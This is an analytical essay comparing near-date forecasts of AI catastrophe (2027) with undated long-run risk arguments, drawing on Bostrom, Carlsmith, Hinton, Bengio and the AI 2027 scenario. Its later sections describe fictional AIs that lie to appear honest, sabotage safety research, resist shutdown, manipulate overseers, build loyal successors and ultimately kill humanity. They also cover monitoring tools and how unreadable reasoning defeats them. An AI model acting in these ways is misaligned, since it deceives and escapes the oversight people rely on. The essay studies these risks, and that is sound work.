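# Near-date AI catastrophe forecasts and long-run concern about AI risk: the 2027 loss-of-control claim

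## What a dated claim about AI catastrophe asserts

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build artificial intelligence (AI) systems that write software, tackle research-level mathematics and work for hours without supervision. Many researchers fear that some developer will build superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They fear that this system will be misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims other than those its developers or users intended, and that people will notice too late to do anything about it. People would then permanently lose control, and might all be killed or survive with no further say in what happens.

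Philosophers such as Nick Bostrom, Toby Ord and Joe Carlsmith have defended the long-run view that AI poses a serious risk of irreversible catastrophe, without committing to a near date. A smaller group holds the short-window view that humans will probably lose control of AI within a few years unless somebody deliberately slows its development, and some of them name 2027.

Warnings that could all be read as "doom by 2027" may predict different events. *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (Mother Jones, November 2026) collected recent warnings from three prominent people. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, expected an "intelligence explosion" in 2027. Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, saw a reasonable chance that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or that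 somebody or something would overthrow the government. Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, thought that some evidence, read naively, implied extreme superintelligence within a year. Mother Jones added that a government overthrow by May 2027 was an outlier prediction even among people worried about AI, most of whom put the extreme risks a few years off.

### Five dates

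An AI timeline is a person's probability distribution over when a stated AI milestone will arrive. People who talk about timelines usually have one of five milestones in mind.

| Event | What "doom by 2027" then means | Could an observer tell at the time? |
|---|---|---|
| AI automates AI research | AI systems do the work of improving AI, with humans hardly involved; nobody need have come to harm | Inside the company, mostly; outsiders depend on what it discloses |
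| Superintelligence arrives | AI outclasses the best humans at nearly everything | Roughly, through tests, with disputes over the threshold |
| The point of no return passes | Human decisions can no longer change the outcome, though daily life may look normal | Probably not |
| A takeover becomes visible | AI systems are openly in charge | Yes |
| People die | Mass death or extinction | Yes |

The AI Futures Project defines its own milestones for the early part of this sequence. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) can do all parts of AI research better than the best human researchers. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive work, so it could automate white-collar jobs. The period between AI that can do AI research and AI far beyond human experts is called takeoff, and forecasters disagree about whether it would last months or decades.

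The same person can give very different odds for different rows. Zvi Mowshowitz, in his newsletter thezvi, puts the chance of an SAR in 2027 not far below 50%. He also thinks it realistic but unlikely that humanity passes the point of no return, or in practice loses control of its future, that year. He could honestly give either answer to a question about "2027" that doesn't name the event.

The gaps between the events can be long, too. In *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander gives a 25% chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, will arrive by 2027. He gives a 25% chance that AI obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in most fields will follow AGI in less than a year, and a 50% chance that it will follow in less than four. For the gap between AGI and the point of no return, he gives a 25%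 chance of less than three years, 50% of less than ten and 75% of less than fifty. If the time until AGI and the time from AGI to the point of no return were independent, the chance of AGI by 2027 followed by a point of no return within three years would be 0.25 × 0.25, or about 6%. They probably aren't independent, since whatever makes AI progress fast would tend to shorten both, and AGI arriving in 2028 or 2029 could add a little to the chance of a point of no return by 2030. Still, the chance of reaching the point of no return, the event that matters most, by 2030 is much smaller than the 25% chance of AGI by 2027.

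### Losing control, and losing the chance to regain it

Loss of control is a state in which humans can no longer correct, stop or redirect the AI systems that shape events. The point of no return is the moment after which human decisions no longer change the outcome.

Vague claims about losing control have already caused confusion. Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, wrote in November 2026 that he was very worried humanity might no longer be in control of its future within three to twelve months. In the replies, which Mowshowitz reproduces, one pseudonymous commentator asked whether people meant something concrete, for instance that AI systems would block an attempt to shut them down. An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" said some people used the phrase as a euphemism for human extinction and others used it to mean a mild and gradual disempowerment.

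A loss of control might also be temporary. If a group of AI agents ran uncontrolled in a company's network for a week before engineers shut them down, humans would have lost and regained control of those agents without passing a point of no return.

The opposite order is possible as well, and it explains why people who worry about AI spend so much time on the third row of the table. Kokotajlo (2020), in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, argued that for planning purposes the date to forecast is the day when people trying to reduce AI risk lose most of their ability to do so. He gave three examples in which this happens before any AI holds power:

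- A company has a superhuman agent safely contained, nobody knows how to align it, and rivals are about to build and release their own.
- Weaker AI systems have become so profitable that political opposition makes it impossible to slow development or to keep them out of positions of power.
- AI persuasion tools have so damaged public debate that no government or AI project will take the risk seriously, although AI is otherwise not very capable.

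In the third case, the point of no return comes before superintelligence and perhaps before automated research, so the five dates usually come in the same order but don't have to.

A critic in the discussion below the essay objected that a point of no return exists only relative to a set of possible interventions. For example, when it becomes too late to stop a falling ball from hitting the ground depends on the net, because a stronger net can catch the ball later in its fall. Kokotajlo agreed, and replied that he had defined the date relative to a "we" with some present amount of influence. The objection seems right. A government able to switch off data centres has a later point of no return than a researcher who can only publish papers, so two forecasters who disagree about the date may simply be assuming different interventions.

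Alexander defines the point of no return more strictly, as the point after which humans would have no plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted to eliminate humanity. The world could pass that point unharmed, because the AI might not want to do so. Under Kokotajlo's definition, the point can pass before any AI has the means to eliminate humanity. Neither event would be obvious when it happened, so "the point of no return will pass in 2027" is about the hardest kind of dated claim to check in 2028.

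### Four steps to a catastrophe by a given date

However one defines the endpoint, the step from "AI will automate research by 2027" to "catastrophe by 2027" takes several further assumptions. A simple version of the argument has four parts:

1. **Milestone.** AI reaches some threshold, such as SAR, by the date.
2. **Fast takeoff.** AI far beyond human experts follows quickly.
3. **Uncorrected misalignment.** The resulting systems have aims their developers did not intend, and nobody fixes this in time.
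4. **Successful takeover.** The systems try to take control, and they win.

The probability of the whole chain is a product of conditional probabilities, in which the vertical bar reads "given":

P(catastrophe) = P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1, 2) × P(4 | 1, 2, 3)

Suppose a forecaster gives these steps probabilities of 0.6, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.6. The running product is 0.36 after the second step, 0.18 after the third and 0.108 after the fourth. She expects the milestone and thinks each later step is at least as likely as not once the earlier ones have happened, but she gives this catastrophe only about an 11% chance of occurring by the date.

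If the milestone arrives and removes all doubt about step 1, her estimate rises from 11% to 18%. To go much higher, she would also have to raise her probabilities for the other three steps. Setting each of them at 0.9 would bring her estimate to about 73%. Evidence that AI is speeding up AI research is therefore highly relevant to the first step but rather less relevant to the last two, which are about the motives of AI systems and what humans and AI could do to each other in a conflict.

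Each probability in the chain has to be conditional on the steps before it. If the forecaster thinks uncorrected misalignment is only 30% likely in general, but 50% likely when progress is so fast that nobody has time to test anything, the chain should use 50%. Using the general 30% would make the result too low.

Another problem is that whoever writes the list chooses the number of steps. Ten steps at 0.8 each also come to 0.11, and a sceptic can make nearly any event look unlikely by dividing it into enough steps and being a little cautious about each one. The chain also describes only one route to catastrophe. A slow takeoff could also end in loss of control, or a small group could use obedient AI to seize power, and these routes add to the total probability.

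The deadline applies to the whole chain. If the milestone arrives in December 2027, steps 2 to 4 must happen within a few weeks to meet it. Someone who expects an SAR sometime in 2027 is more or less committed to a later date for the steps that follow, unless the takeoff is extraordinarily short.

### The same P(doom), different next three years

Surveys and interviews often ask people for their P(doom), the probability they assign to an existential catastrophe from AI. The number means little unless they specify the outcome (extinction, or any permanent loss of human control) and the period (by 2030, by 2100, or ever). Even then, a single probability for a whole century doesn't show how the risk is spread over the years.

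Suppose two people each have a P(doom) of 30% by 2100. The first thinks of AI risk as a steady background danger and spreads it evenly over the 74 years from 2027 to 2100. An even spread here means a constant yearly risk *h*, such that the chance of getting through all 74 years is 70%:

(1 − h)^74 = 0.7, so h ≈ 0.0048

That comes to about 0.5% a year. Over the first three years the risk is 1 − 0.7^(3/74), or about 1.4%.

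The second person thinks there is a 50% chance that superintelligence arrives by the end of 2029 and, if it does, a 60% chance of disaster soon after. Multiplying the two gives 30% again, but this time all of the risk falls between 2027 and 2029 (ignoring the case in which superintelligence arrives just before the deadline and disaster follows just after it). This person's risk over those three years is about twenty times the first person's.

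Their estimates would also change differently if 2029 passed without a catastrophe. The first person would still put the risk for the remaining years at about 29%. The second, if superintelligence had not arrived, would put it at zero. This is odd because someone who gives superintelligence an even chance of arriving by 2029 would normally put much of the remaining probability on the decades after, and applying the same 60% risk to those later arrivals would push the total toward 60%. To keep the total at 30%, the second person must believe either that superintelligence will arrive by 2029 or not this century, or that a later arrival would be safe because people had used the extra time well.

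### Most likely year, middle year, and "if nobody slows down"

A forecaster who names a year may mean the mode, the single most likely year, or the median, the year by which the event is as likely as not to have happened. These coincide in a symmetrical distribution, but AI timelines are seldom symmetrical. They tend to peak in the next few years, because current trends point there, and to have a long tail over later decades in case those trends break.

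The most likely year for a milestone can be several years earlier than the median year. Suppose someone gives a milestone a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 16% in 2028, 12% in 2029 and 8% in 2030, with the remaining 44% spread thinly over later years. The mode is 2027, but the median is 2030, because the cumulative probability is 48% by the end of 2029 and 56% by the end of 2030. This person can truthfully say that 2027 is the most likely year and also that there is an 80% chance the milestone won't arrive that year.

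*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the best-known dated forecast, told a month-by-month story of how superhuman AI might arrive, and many readers took its title for a firm prediction. In November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note explaining that 2027 had been their modal year at publication and that their medians were somewhat later. By those medians, 2027 would more likely than not end without AGI. Alexander's forecast for AGI is similarly lopsided, with a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. The second quarter of his probability is spread over seven years and the third over eleven.

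Many near-date forecasts carry a condition as well. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, wrote that an SAR would likely arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". To turn a conditional forecast into a plain one, a reader needs two more numbers: the chance of a slowdown, and the chance that the milestone arrives anyway. Say the conditional forecast is 60%, a slowdown has a 30% chance, and with a slowdown the milestone has only a 10% chance of arriving on time. Then

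0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.45

and "likely in 2027" has become "slightly less likely than not", with no disagreement about the technology.

Conditions like this make a forecast hard to score. If governments or companies halt development next spring and no SAR appears, the forecast was neither right nor wrong, and people can argue about whether the halt was "substantial" or "deliberate". Lifland and colleagues also want the condition to fail, since they call for an industry-wide pause in the same post. If their warning led to a pause, there would be no proof that it had been correct. Delays caused by a chip shortage or a stalled research method still count against the forecast, because they are not deliberate slowdowns.

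Probabilities of catastrophe come with conditions too, and these are easily lost when people repeat the figures. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, puts the chance of an AI takeover at about 50% if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can. He hopes for better odds, but judges the risk exceptionally high even under realistic policy. "Christiano says 50%" omits the condition and makes an estimate of how likely a takeover is sound like a prediction of when it will happen. His warning about next year is a separate claim.

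### When, and how bad

A person can expect superintelligence to arrive early or late, and can think disaster likely or unlikely if it does arrive, which gives four combinations. The figures below are invented, and they assume that superintelligence is certain to arrive by 2100, that any disaster follows immediately, and that the odds of disaster do not depend on the arrival date.

| View | Superintelligence by end of 2029 | Disaster, given superintelligence | Disaster by end of 2029 | Disaster by 2100 |
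|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soon, and catastrophe likely | 70% | 60% | 42% | 60% |
| Soon, and catastrophe unlikely | 70% | 5% | 3.5% | 5% |
| Late, and catastrophe likely | 5% | 60% | 3% | 60% |
| Late, and catastrophe unlikely | 5% | 5% | 0.25% | 5% |

Only the first row matches the short-window view. The people in the middle two rows are easy to confuse in an argument about the next few years, because both put the chance of disaster by 2029 at around 3%. One expects enormous change within three years and trusts developers to handle it. The other expects little change by 2029 but thinks a catastrophe is more likely than not in the long run. Evidence that AI progress has sped up would alarm this second person far more than the one who trusts developers.

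The last assumption behind the table is its weakest, because the two questions are somewhat linked in practice. An early arrival leaves less time for alignment research and for writing laws. Lifland and colleagues say that companies are not on track to align an SAR, partly because time is short. One can also argue that a later arrival would be more dangerous, because the world would by then have far more computing hardware for a new system to run on. Either way, someone who moves a timeline forward by three years will probably revise their P(doom) too, so it helps to check which of the two numbers the new evidence directly bears on.

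## Serious long-run risk without a date

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) contains the best-known argument for the long-run view, and it starts from two claims about intelligent agents.

The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal, something an agent wants for its own sake. A brilliant system might want to cure diseases or to make as many paperclips as possible. On this view, a sufficiently intelligent machine wouldn't necessarily work out what is right and then do it, though people often assume it would. Carlsmith (2021) illustrates the point in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* with suicide chess, a game in which each player tries to lose. A program that gets better at suicide chess doesn't start trying to win, or to reduce poverty, however much it learns about what humans mean by "good".

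The other claim, instrumental convergence, is that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate aims. An AI that wants to prove a theorem and an AI that wants to make paperclips will both do better if they have more computers and money and if nobody switches them off or changes their goals. Humans would be in the way of both AIs, even if neither hated people, because humans could switch them off and use resources the AIs could use. An AI that understood this would have a reason to behave well while it was still weak, so good behaviour in early tests wouldn't prove much.

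The orthogonality thesis and instrumental convergence would apply equally to a system built next spring and one built in 2090, but they don't show that disaster is likely. The orthogonality thesis is about what is possible in principle, and Carlsmith notes that intelligence and good aims might still tend to go together in practice. Instrumental convergence only makes an AI dangerous if its goals conflict with ours and it is capable enough to get its way. So the argument also needs reasons to think that developers will struggle to give AI the right goals and won't be able to contain the result. Bostrom spends much of *Superintelligence* on those two points.

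Toby Ord estimated in *The Precipice* (2020) that the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI over the next century is about one in ten. He defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, including extinction and a future in which people survive with no prospect of regaining control. The figure doesn't show which part of the century is most dangerous.

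### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, broke the argument into six premises and gave each a probability. The premises concern AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as science, hacking or political strategy. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they understand the world well enough to see what they would gain from power over people. Carlsmith calls them "APS" systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware. They could fall well short of superintelligence.

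| By 2070 | Probability, given the rows above | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| APS systems that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
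| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The opening 65% is a forecast of AI progress, and Carlsmith invites readers to replace it with their own.

He puts the probability of strong incentives at 80% because planning seems useful for many of the jobs people want AI to do. He mainly doubted this because collections of specialised systems might do those jobs just as well. That looks less likely now than it did in 2021, since companies already sell AI agents that plan and carry out long tasks.

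Carlsmith gives the alignment premise a probability of only 40%. He expects perfect alignment to be very hard, because developers select systems that score well on visible behaviour without directly controlling or understanding the systems' goals. But to be safe enough, a system only has to avoid seeking power in the situations it meets, and he thinks training hard against visible power-seeking might help a lot. He also expects ordinary testing to catch many of the remaining problems unless the system deceives its testers.

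A trillion dollars of damage is roughly six times the damage from Hurricane Katrina. Carlsmith expects smaller accidents to come first and to make some developers more careful. He still gives this premise a 65% probability, because many companies and countries will be able to build such systems, and the less responsible ones may put pressure on everyone else.

Carlsmith gives the next premise 40% because a trillion-dollar disaster is still far from the end of human control. After several well-known nuclear accidents, countries such as the United States cut back on nuclear power. A frightening AI failure could likewise lead to new laws, or even a worldwide ban on some systems. However, people need time to learn from one failure before the next. Carlsmith says automated AI development could shorten that time, so the speed of takeoff matters much more to his argument than the calendar year.

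In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate from about 5% to more than 10%. Shorter timelines can't explain the whole increase, because even if APS systems were certain to arrive by 2070, his other five numbers would give only 7.9%. He must also have become more pessimistic about a later step, or about routes to catastrophe that the six premises leave out.

None of these numbers is very stable. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for each premise, the overall estimate ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. He also merged the six premises into three, in case the number of steps was making the estimate too low, and got about 5% again. That is a fairly weak check, since he was used to thinking in terms of the original six.

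He chose 2070 so that he and many of his readers could expect to live to see whether the claims were right. He says the main arguments don't require AI to arrive in any particular period, and a later deadline would raise his total risk estimate. Readers can't tell from his figures how likely he thought a catastrophe was by 2030.

### What hundreds of experts could sign

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence Statement on AI Risk. Its signatories said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside other society-wide risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. According to Fortune (2023), hundreds of experts signed it, including OpenAI's Sam Altman and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who was listed first.

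The sentence is 22 words long and leaves out nearly everything the signatories might have argued about. Someone who expected superintelligence by 2028 could sign it, and so could someone who saw a 2% chance of extinction over the next hundred years. They didn't have to agree on how AI might kill people or what should be done about it. Fortune described the signatories as calling for urgent regulation, but the sentence doesn't mention regulation, and a signatory could have preferred more research or voluntary action by companies.

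The Statement is therefore good evidence that many well-informed people took the risk of extinction from AI seriously by 2023. It does not support a 2027 date, because it provides no evidence that they expected extinction soon.

### Near-certain catastrophe at an unknown time

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute are far more pessimistic than Ord or Carlsmith. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues that if anyone builds superintelligence using anything like present methods, everyone on Earth will die.

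International Business Times Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* identifies three claims behind the long-run concern about AI risk. The first is that AI capability has no natural ceiling at the human level. The second is that the goals developers specify in training won't remain the goals that matter once a system can rewrite itself. The third is that engineers can't inspect a system to find out what it is planning, because developers "grow" neural networks instead of designing them.

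Engineers train modern AI models rather than writing their behaviour line by line. Training adjusts a vast number of numerical settings until the model's outputs score well, and nobody can reliably read the model's goals off those settings. A model might score well because it has the goals its developers wanted, or because it has other goals that happened to produce the same behaviour during training. If a model with other goals became superintelligent, the difference could show up only when it was too late to correct.

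The book's thesis depends on two conditions, that somebody builds superintelligence and that they use present methods. Neither specifies a date, so a person can be nearly certain of the thesis without knowing when anyone will build superintelligence.

In Carlsmith's table, this kind of pessimism can produce a high estimate of risk without a near date. If a reader keeps his 65% and 80% for the first two rows and sets each of the other four at 95%, the chance of catastrophe by 2070 rises from 5% to 42%. Most of the remaining doubt is about whether anyone will build such systems by then, rather than what would happen if they did. The same reader could still expect almost no risk before 2030.

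Yudkowsky wants drastic action but does not think time is nearly up. International Business Times Australia recalls that in a 2023 article for Time, he argued for destroying data centres by air strike in countries that break agreed limits on computing power. If the first superintelligence is almost sure to kill everyone, and nobody can tell beforehand which training run will produce it, people have a strong reason to stop any run that might, whether the dangerous one is two years away or twenty.

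### How Hinton's and Bengio's ranges have shortened

Hinton won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, and he left Google in 2023 to talk freely about the risks of AI. He has since made several forecasts with timeframes, some about AI becoming smarter than people and some about human extinction.

In December 2024 Geoffrey Hinton put the chance that AI would cause human extinction within three decades at 10–20%, according to Magyar Nemzet's *A mesterséges intelligencia a következő harminc évben kiirthatja az emberiséget* (2024). He had previously said 10%. On 9 September 2026 the BBC's Victoria Derbyshire asked him about a prediction that there was a more than 10% chance of AI killing all humans within a decade. NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?* quotes his reply that 10% was "not an unreasonable estimate", that it would be "very foolish" to put the risk as low as 1%,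 and that nobody really knew how to estimate it. In October he again gave 10–20%, this time over the coming decades, according to ifeng's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026). His November comments come from a report in the Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala (2026).

| Hinton's statement | AI smarter than people | Human extinction from AI |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Probably within 20 years, in most experts' view | 10–20% within 30 years |
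| September 2026 | Perhaps within 10 years (but see below) | 10% within 10 years is "not an unreasonable estimate" |
| October 2026 | No figure | 10–20% over the coming decades |
| November 2026 | In 3–10 years | Backs others' estimate of over 10% within 10 years |

News outlets disagree about what Hinton meant by one of the September figures. He told the BBC that he used to think in terms of 30 to 50 years, then 10 to 20, and now perhaps 10 or less. ifeng's *AI教父”辛顿* (2026) presents this as the time until a catastrophe might happen. Srugim's *אבי הבינה המלאכותית" מזהיר* describes a similar shift, from decades to possibly less than one decade, in his estimate of when AI will become smarter than people. Srugim's reading fits better with what he said in November, when he gave 3–10 years for smarter-than-human AI and only a minority chance of extinction within ten. Someone who read only ifeng's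 version could easily conclude that Hinton expects human extinction by 2036.

His probabilities aren't entirely consistent either. If the 10–20% risk he gave in 2024 were spread evenly over thirty years, about 3.5–7% would fall in the first ten, so 10% within the next decade is a higher near-term risk than that range implied. But if the risk stayed at 10% a decade, the total would reach 27% after thirty years, well above the 10–20% he repeated in October. He may think that most of the danger comes early. More likely, he doesn't intend the numbers to be this precise, since he has often said that nobody can estimate them.

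Hinton clearly expects advanced AI sooner than he used to, but his estimate of the chance of human extinction has stayed around 10–20%. Even a 10% chance within a decade is far lower than the short-window view implies.

Yoshua Bengio, another founder of modern AI, has moved in the same direction. In a TED talk quoted by International Business Times Australia, he said of the technology's arrival that researchers had expected it in "decades or centuries" but that it "might be just in a few years". Yeni Şafak's *Canadian AI pioneer warns of human extinction threat* reports that he warned of possible extinction on CTV News in September 2026, saying that the summer's incidents had shown AI systems with goals of their own escaping containment. He gave no odds and thought there was still time to put safeguards in place.

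Bengio explained more of his reasoning in a blog post that month. According to 董's summary in *AI真的会毁灭人类吗？*, he thinks AI systems already have the hacking and persuasion skills to do serious harm, and can now plan over days or weeks. He worries that companies' attempts to fix misalignment may be hiding it, by rewarding systems that cheat without getting caught. If he is right, Carlsmith was too hopeful about how much ordinary testing would reveal. In late November, Bengio told CBS News in *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says* that the race was already under way, though the danger could still be far off.

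### Can "eventually" guide action?

Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, thinks estimates like Hinton's are harmful. The Bengali newspaper Ajker Patrika quotes him as saying that the 10–20% estimate isn't based on science or research, and that a number doesn't become scientific because a scientist says it. Hinton replied that nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing, and that he was trying to convey that the danger is real, not to predict a particular event.

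Huang is right that the 10% is not derived from data. Carlsmith, who offers his own numbers as rough guesses, has the best reply, which is that people who refuse to forecast still have to act, and their actions amount to bets about the future. A government that spends nothing on AI safety is in effect betting that the risk is small or far away, and it has no better data than Hinton.

The bus example is also a partial answer to the complaint about dates. The passenger's risk comes from boarding, so she can decide to wait for a safer bus without knowing when this one would crash. Likewise, if the danger comes from building a certain kind of AI, developers can wait until they know how to make it safe, whenever that is. The example is less useful for judging how much to give up by waiting, because a 10% risk over several decades is less urgent than a 10% risk this afternoon.

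A more troubling objection is that an undated warning can never be proved wrong. If no catastrophe has happened by 2040, the person who gave the warning can say that the danger still lies ahead. Carlsmith's deadline avoids this problem, but his forecast can't be checked as a whole until 2070. In the meantime, people can check the separate steps: whether AI systems seek power unprompted, whether tests catch them, and whether companies and governments become more careful after accidents. Good news on all three should lower a person's estimate of the risk well before any deadline passes.

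In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, compares AI risk to an asteroid on course to hit the Earth in several decades. Nobody would think it too soon to start work on deflecting it. This is a good reply to people who say distant risks can wait, but the asteroid has a known date, which the long-run view lacks.

Someone who wants to act on the long-run view needs at least a rough range of dates for when superintelligence might arrive. Suppose that making superintelligence safe would take fifteen years of research, and that superintelligence is equally likely to arrive in any of the next sixty years. If the research starts now, it has a 75% chance of finishing in time. If it starts in ten years, the chance falls to 58%. Starting now is therefore better, even without a forecast of a near date. But if superintelligence were certain to be at least two hundred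 years away, a ten-year delay would hardly matter.

The long-run view therefore gives good reasons to begin slow work early, such as training researchers, developing better tests and drafting laws. It is much less helpful to someone choosing between a research programme that will produce results in 2040 and emergency measures that might only matter if superintelligence arrives in 2028. That choice depends on how likely superintelligence is to arrive in the next few years, and Bostrom's two claims are equally compatible with nearly all of the probability falling in that period or almost none of it.

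## The case that control could be lost around 2027

Bostrom's argument supports a date as near as 2027 only if we also assume that AI will soon do most of the work of AI research, and that progress will then be too fast for humans to check what they are building. *AI 2027* is the most detailed attempt to show how that could happen.

Kokotajlo had already written a similar forecast, *What 2026 Looks Like*, in August 2021. Kokotajlo and colleagues admit that it got many things wrong, but he correctly anticipated export controls on AI chips and $100 million training runs more than a year before ChatGPT's release. OpenAI later hired him, and he left in mid-2024 after a public falling-out. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, he then founded the AI Futures Project to write the promised sequel, since he hadn't been free to speculate in public while at OpenAI.

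The team wrote the new story one period at a time, then threw away the finished draft and wrote it again. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises and collected comments from more than a hundred people. They say they aimed for accuracy and had no particular ending in mind. They warn that the part up to the end of 2026 is much better grounded than the rest, because it mostly extends existing trends. After that, they had to guess how AI would change the pace of AI research.

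### Agents that build better agents

The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose rivals are three to nine months behind. OpenBrain builds a series of systems, Agent-1, Agent-2 and so on, and focuses on making them good at AI research so that each helps build the next.

Kokotajlo and colleagues measure this help with a multiplier. A multiplier of 3 means OpenBrain makes as much progress on algorithms in one week as it would in three weeks without AI.

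| Date in the story | System | Multiplier | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5 | Codes very well, but needs careful management |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3 | Nearly matches the top human experts at designing and running experiments |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 4, rising to 10 by June | Codes better than any human, and does it fast and cheaply |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | 50 | Does AI research better than any human |
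| November 2027 | Agent-5 | No figure | Is far beyond the best human genius at AI research |

These speed-ups are smaller than the number of AI workers would suggest. In March 2027 OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which together can code as much as 50,000 of the best human coders working at thirty times normal speed. Research goes only four times faster, because the copies have to wait for experiments to run and each extra coder adds less than the one before.

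The multiplier also applies only to progress in algorithms, the methods for turning computing power into capable AI. Kokotajlo and colleagues attribute about half of normal AI progress to better algorithms and half to more computing power, which keeps growing at its usual pace in the story. So when algorithms improve ten times faster, AI as a whole improves only about five times faster.

In February 2027, just after OpenBrain has shown Agent-2 to the US government, Chinese spies steal it. They use an insider's login to copy the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system, in small pieces from about 25 servers. The theft takes less than two hours. The Chinese company DeepCent soon has Agent-2 working on its research, and OpenBrain never gets more than a few months ahead again. Nearly every later decision to keep going depends on that narrow lead.

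Agent-3 follows in March, after two breakthroughs. One is a training method in which OpenBrain lets a model spend a lot of time and computing power on a problem, keeps the good answers, and trains a new model to reach them quickly. It can then repeat the process with the new model.

The other breakthrough lets a model think in long lists of numbers instead of words. Until then, researchers could get a good idea of a model's reasoning by reading its "chain of thought", the notes it writes to itself while working through a problem. The lists can carry over a thousand times more information than written notes, but nobody can read them.

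A lot depends on this second change. Kokotajlo and colleagues write that if the first AI systems to automate research still reason mostly in honest English, misalignment will be much easier to notice and the whole story becomes more optimistic. As far as they knew in April 2025, no leading company had used the technique in its best models.

In the story, OpenBrain's safety team trains Agent-3 to be honest, and it tells fewer lies as training goes on. The team can't tell whether Agent-3 has become more honest or better at lying. Agent-3 tries to do what looks good to OpenBrain rather than what is good, though it isn't plotting against anyone.

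### The evidence against Agent-4

By September, 300,000 copies of Agent-4 are running, each thinking at roughly 50 times human speed, and OpenBrain makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. Most of its staff can hardly follow what is going on.

Agent-4 is misaligned because its training mainly rewarded it for succeeding at hard tasks. OpenBrain also rewarded honesty, but outside a few areas where it could check the answers, it couldn't distinguish honest claims from ones that only looked honest. Agent-4 develops the goals of continuing AI research, gaining influence and avoiding shutdown, and it gives almost no weight to what humans want.

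In AI 2027, Agent-4 doesn't try to escape, because OpenBrain is about to let it design Agent-5. Its best plan is to seem trustworthy and build a successor that shares its goals. To keep this option open, it quietly does bad work on the small part of safety research that might expose it.

OpenBrain finds two pieces of evidence against Agent-4. When researchers add random noise to copies of it, the copies get better at some safety research, as expected if Agent-4 had been using some of its intelligence to do the work badly. Detectors trained to recognise patterns in a model's internal activity also show that Agent-4 often thinks about deception and AI takeover, sometimes during unrelated tasks.

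Neither finding proves much, because the detectors sometimes give false alarms and noise can have strange effects on a neural network. The safety team wants to stop using Agent-4 until they know more. But DeepCent is two months behind, and a pause might let China take the lead.

In October, somebody leaks the safety team's memo to the New York Times. There is a public outcry, and the government sets up a committee with OpenBrain to oversee the company. The committee has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4, and the story has a separate branch for each choice.

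### Two votes of six to four

In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. OpenBrain makes quick fixes that remove the warning signs but not the problem. Agent-4 designs Agent-5 to protect and empower Agent-4, and in November OpenBrain deploys Agent-5 inside the company.

Agent-5 is extremely good at office politics. It shows the committee evidence that it is safe and useful, and hides evidence that would worry them. China, now three months behind and frightened, offers big concessions in return for a treaty to pause development. The President turns the offer down because America is winning.

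By the end of December 2027, Agent-5 is advising members of Congress, cabinet officials and military leaders. It could perhaps launch a coup, but humans could probably still switch it off, so it keeps making itself useful. Kokotajlo and colleagues write that this was probably "the last month in which humans had any plausible chance of exercising ...".

Hardly anyone in the story notices. The economy is booming, people have wonderful new apps, and politics has become friendlier. In 2028, people mock those who warned about AI, because the disasters they predicted haven't happened. Agent-5 and its Chinese counterpart each persuade their military that the other side is building terrifying weapons, and both countries fill special economic zones with robot factories. In 2029 the two AIs negotiate a peace deal under which a single new system, Consensus-1, replaces them both. The humans believe it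 will serve everyone, but it serves a compromise between the two AIs' goals.

Consensus-1 waits because every extra month of building makes it more certain to win. In mid-2030, it releases biological weapons in major cities and kills nearly everyone within hours.

In the scenario, people lose control at the end of 2027 and die about two and a half years later. Someone who checked the forecast at the start of 2028 by looking for a catastrophe would have concluded that it was wrong. Kokotajlo had written in 2020 about this gap between the point of no return and visible harm, and most of the plot depends on it.

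In the "slowdown" ending of *AI 2027*, the same committee votes 6–4 the other way. OpenBrain cuts the link that lets copies of Agent-4 share memories, so they have to send each other messages in English. It also brings in several dozen outside safety experts, who put the same questions to separate copies and get contradictory answers. The experts work out that Agent-4 has been hiding discoveries about how to read and shape an AI's goals, and OpenBrain shuts it down.

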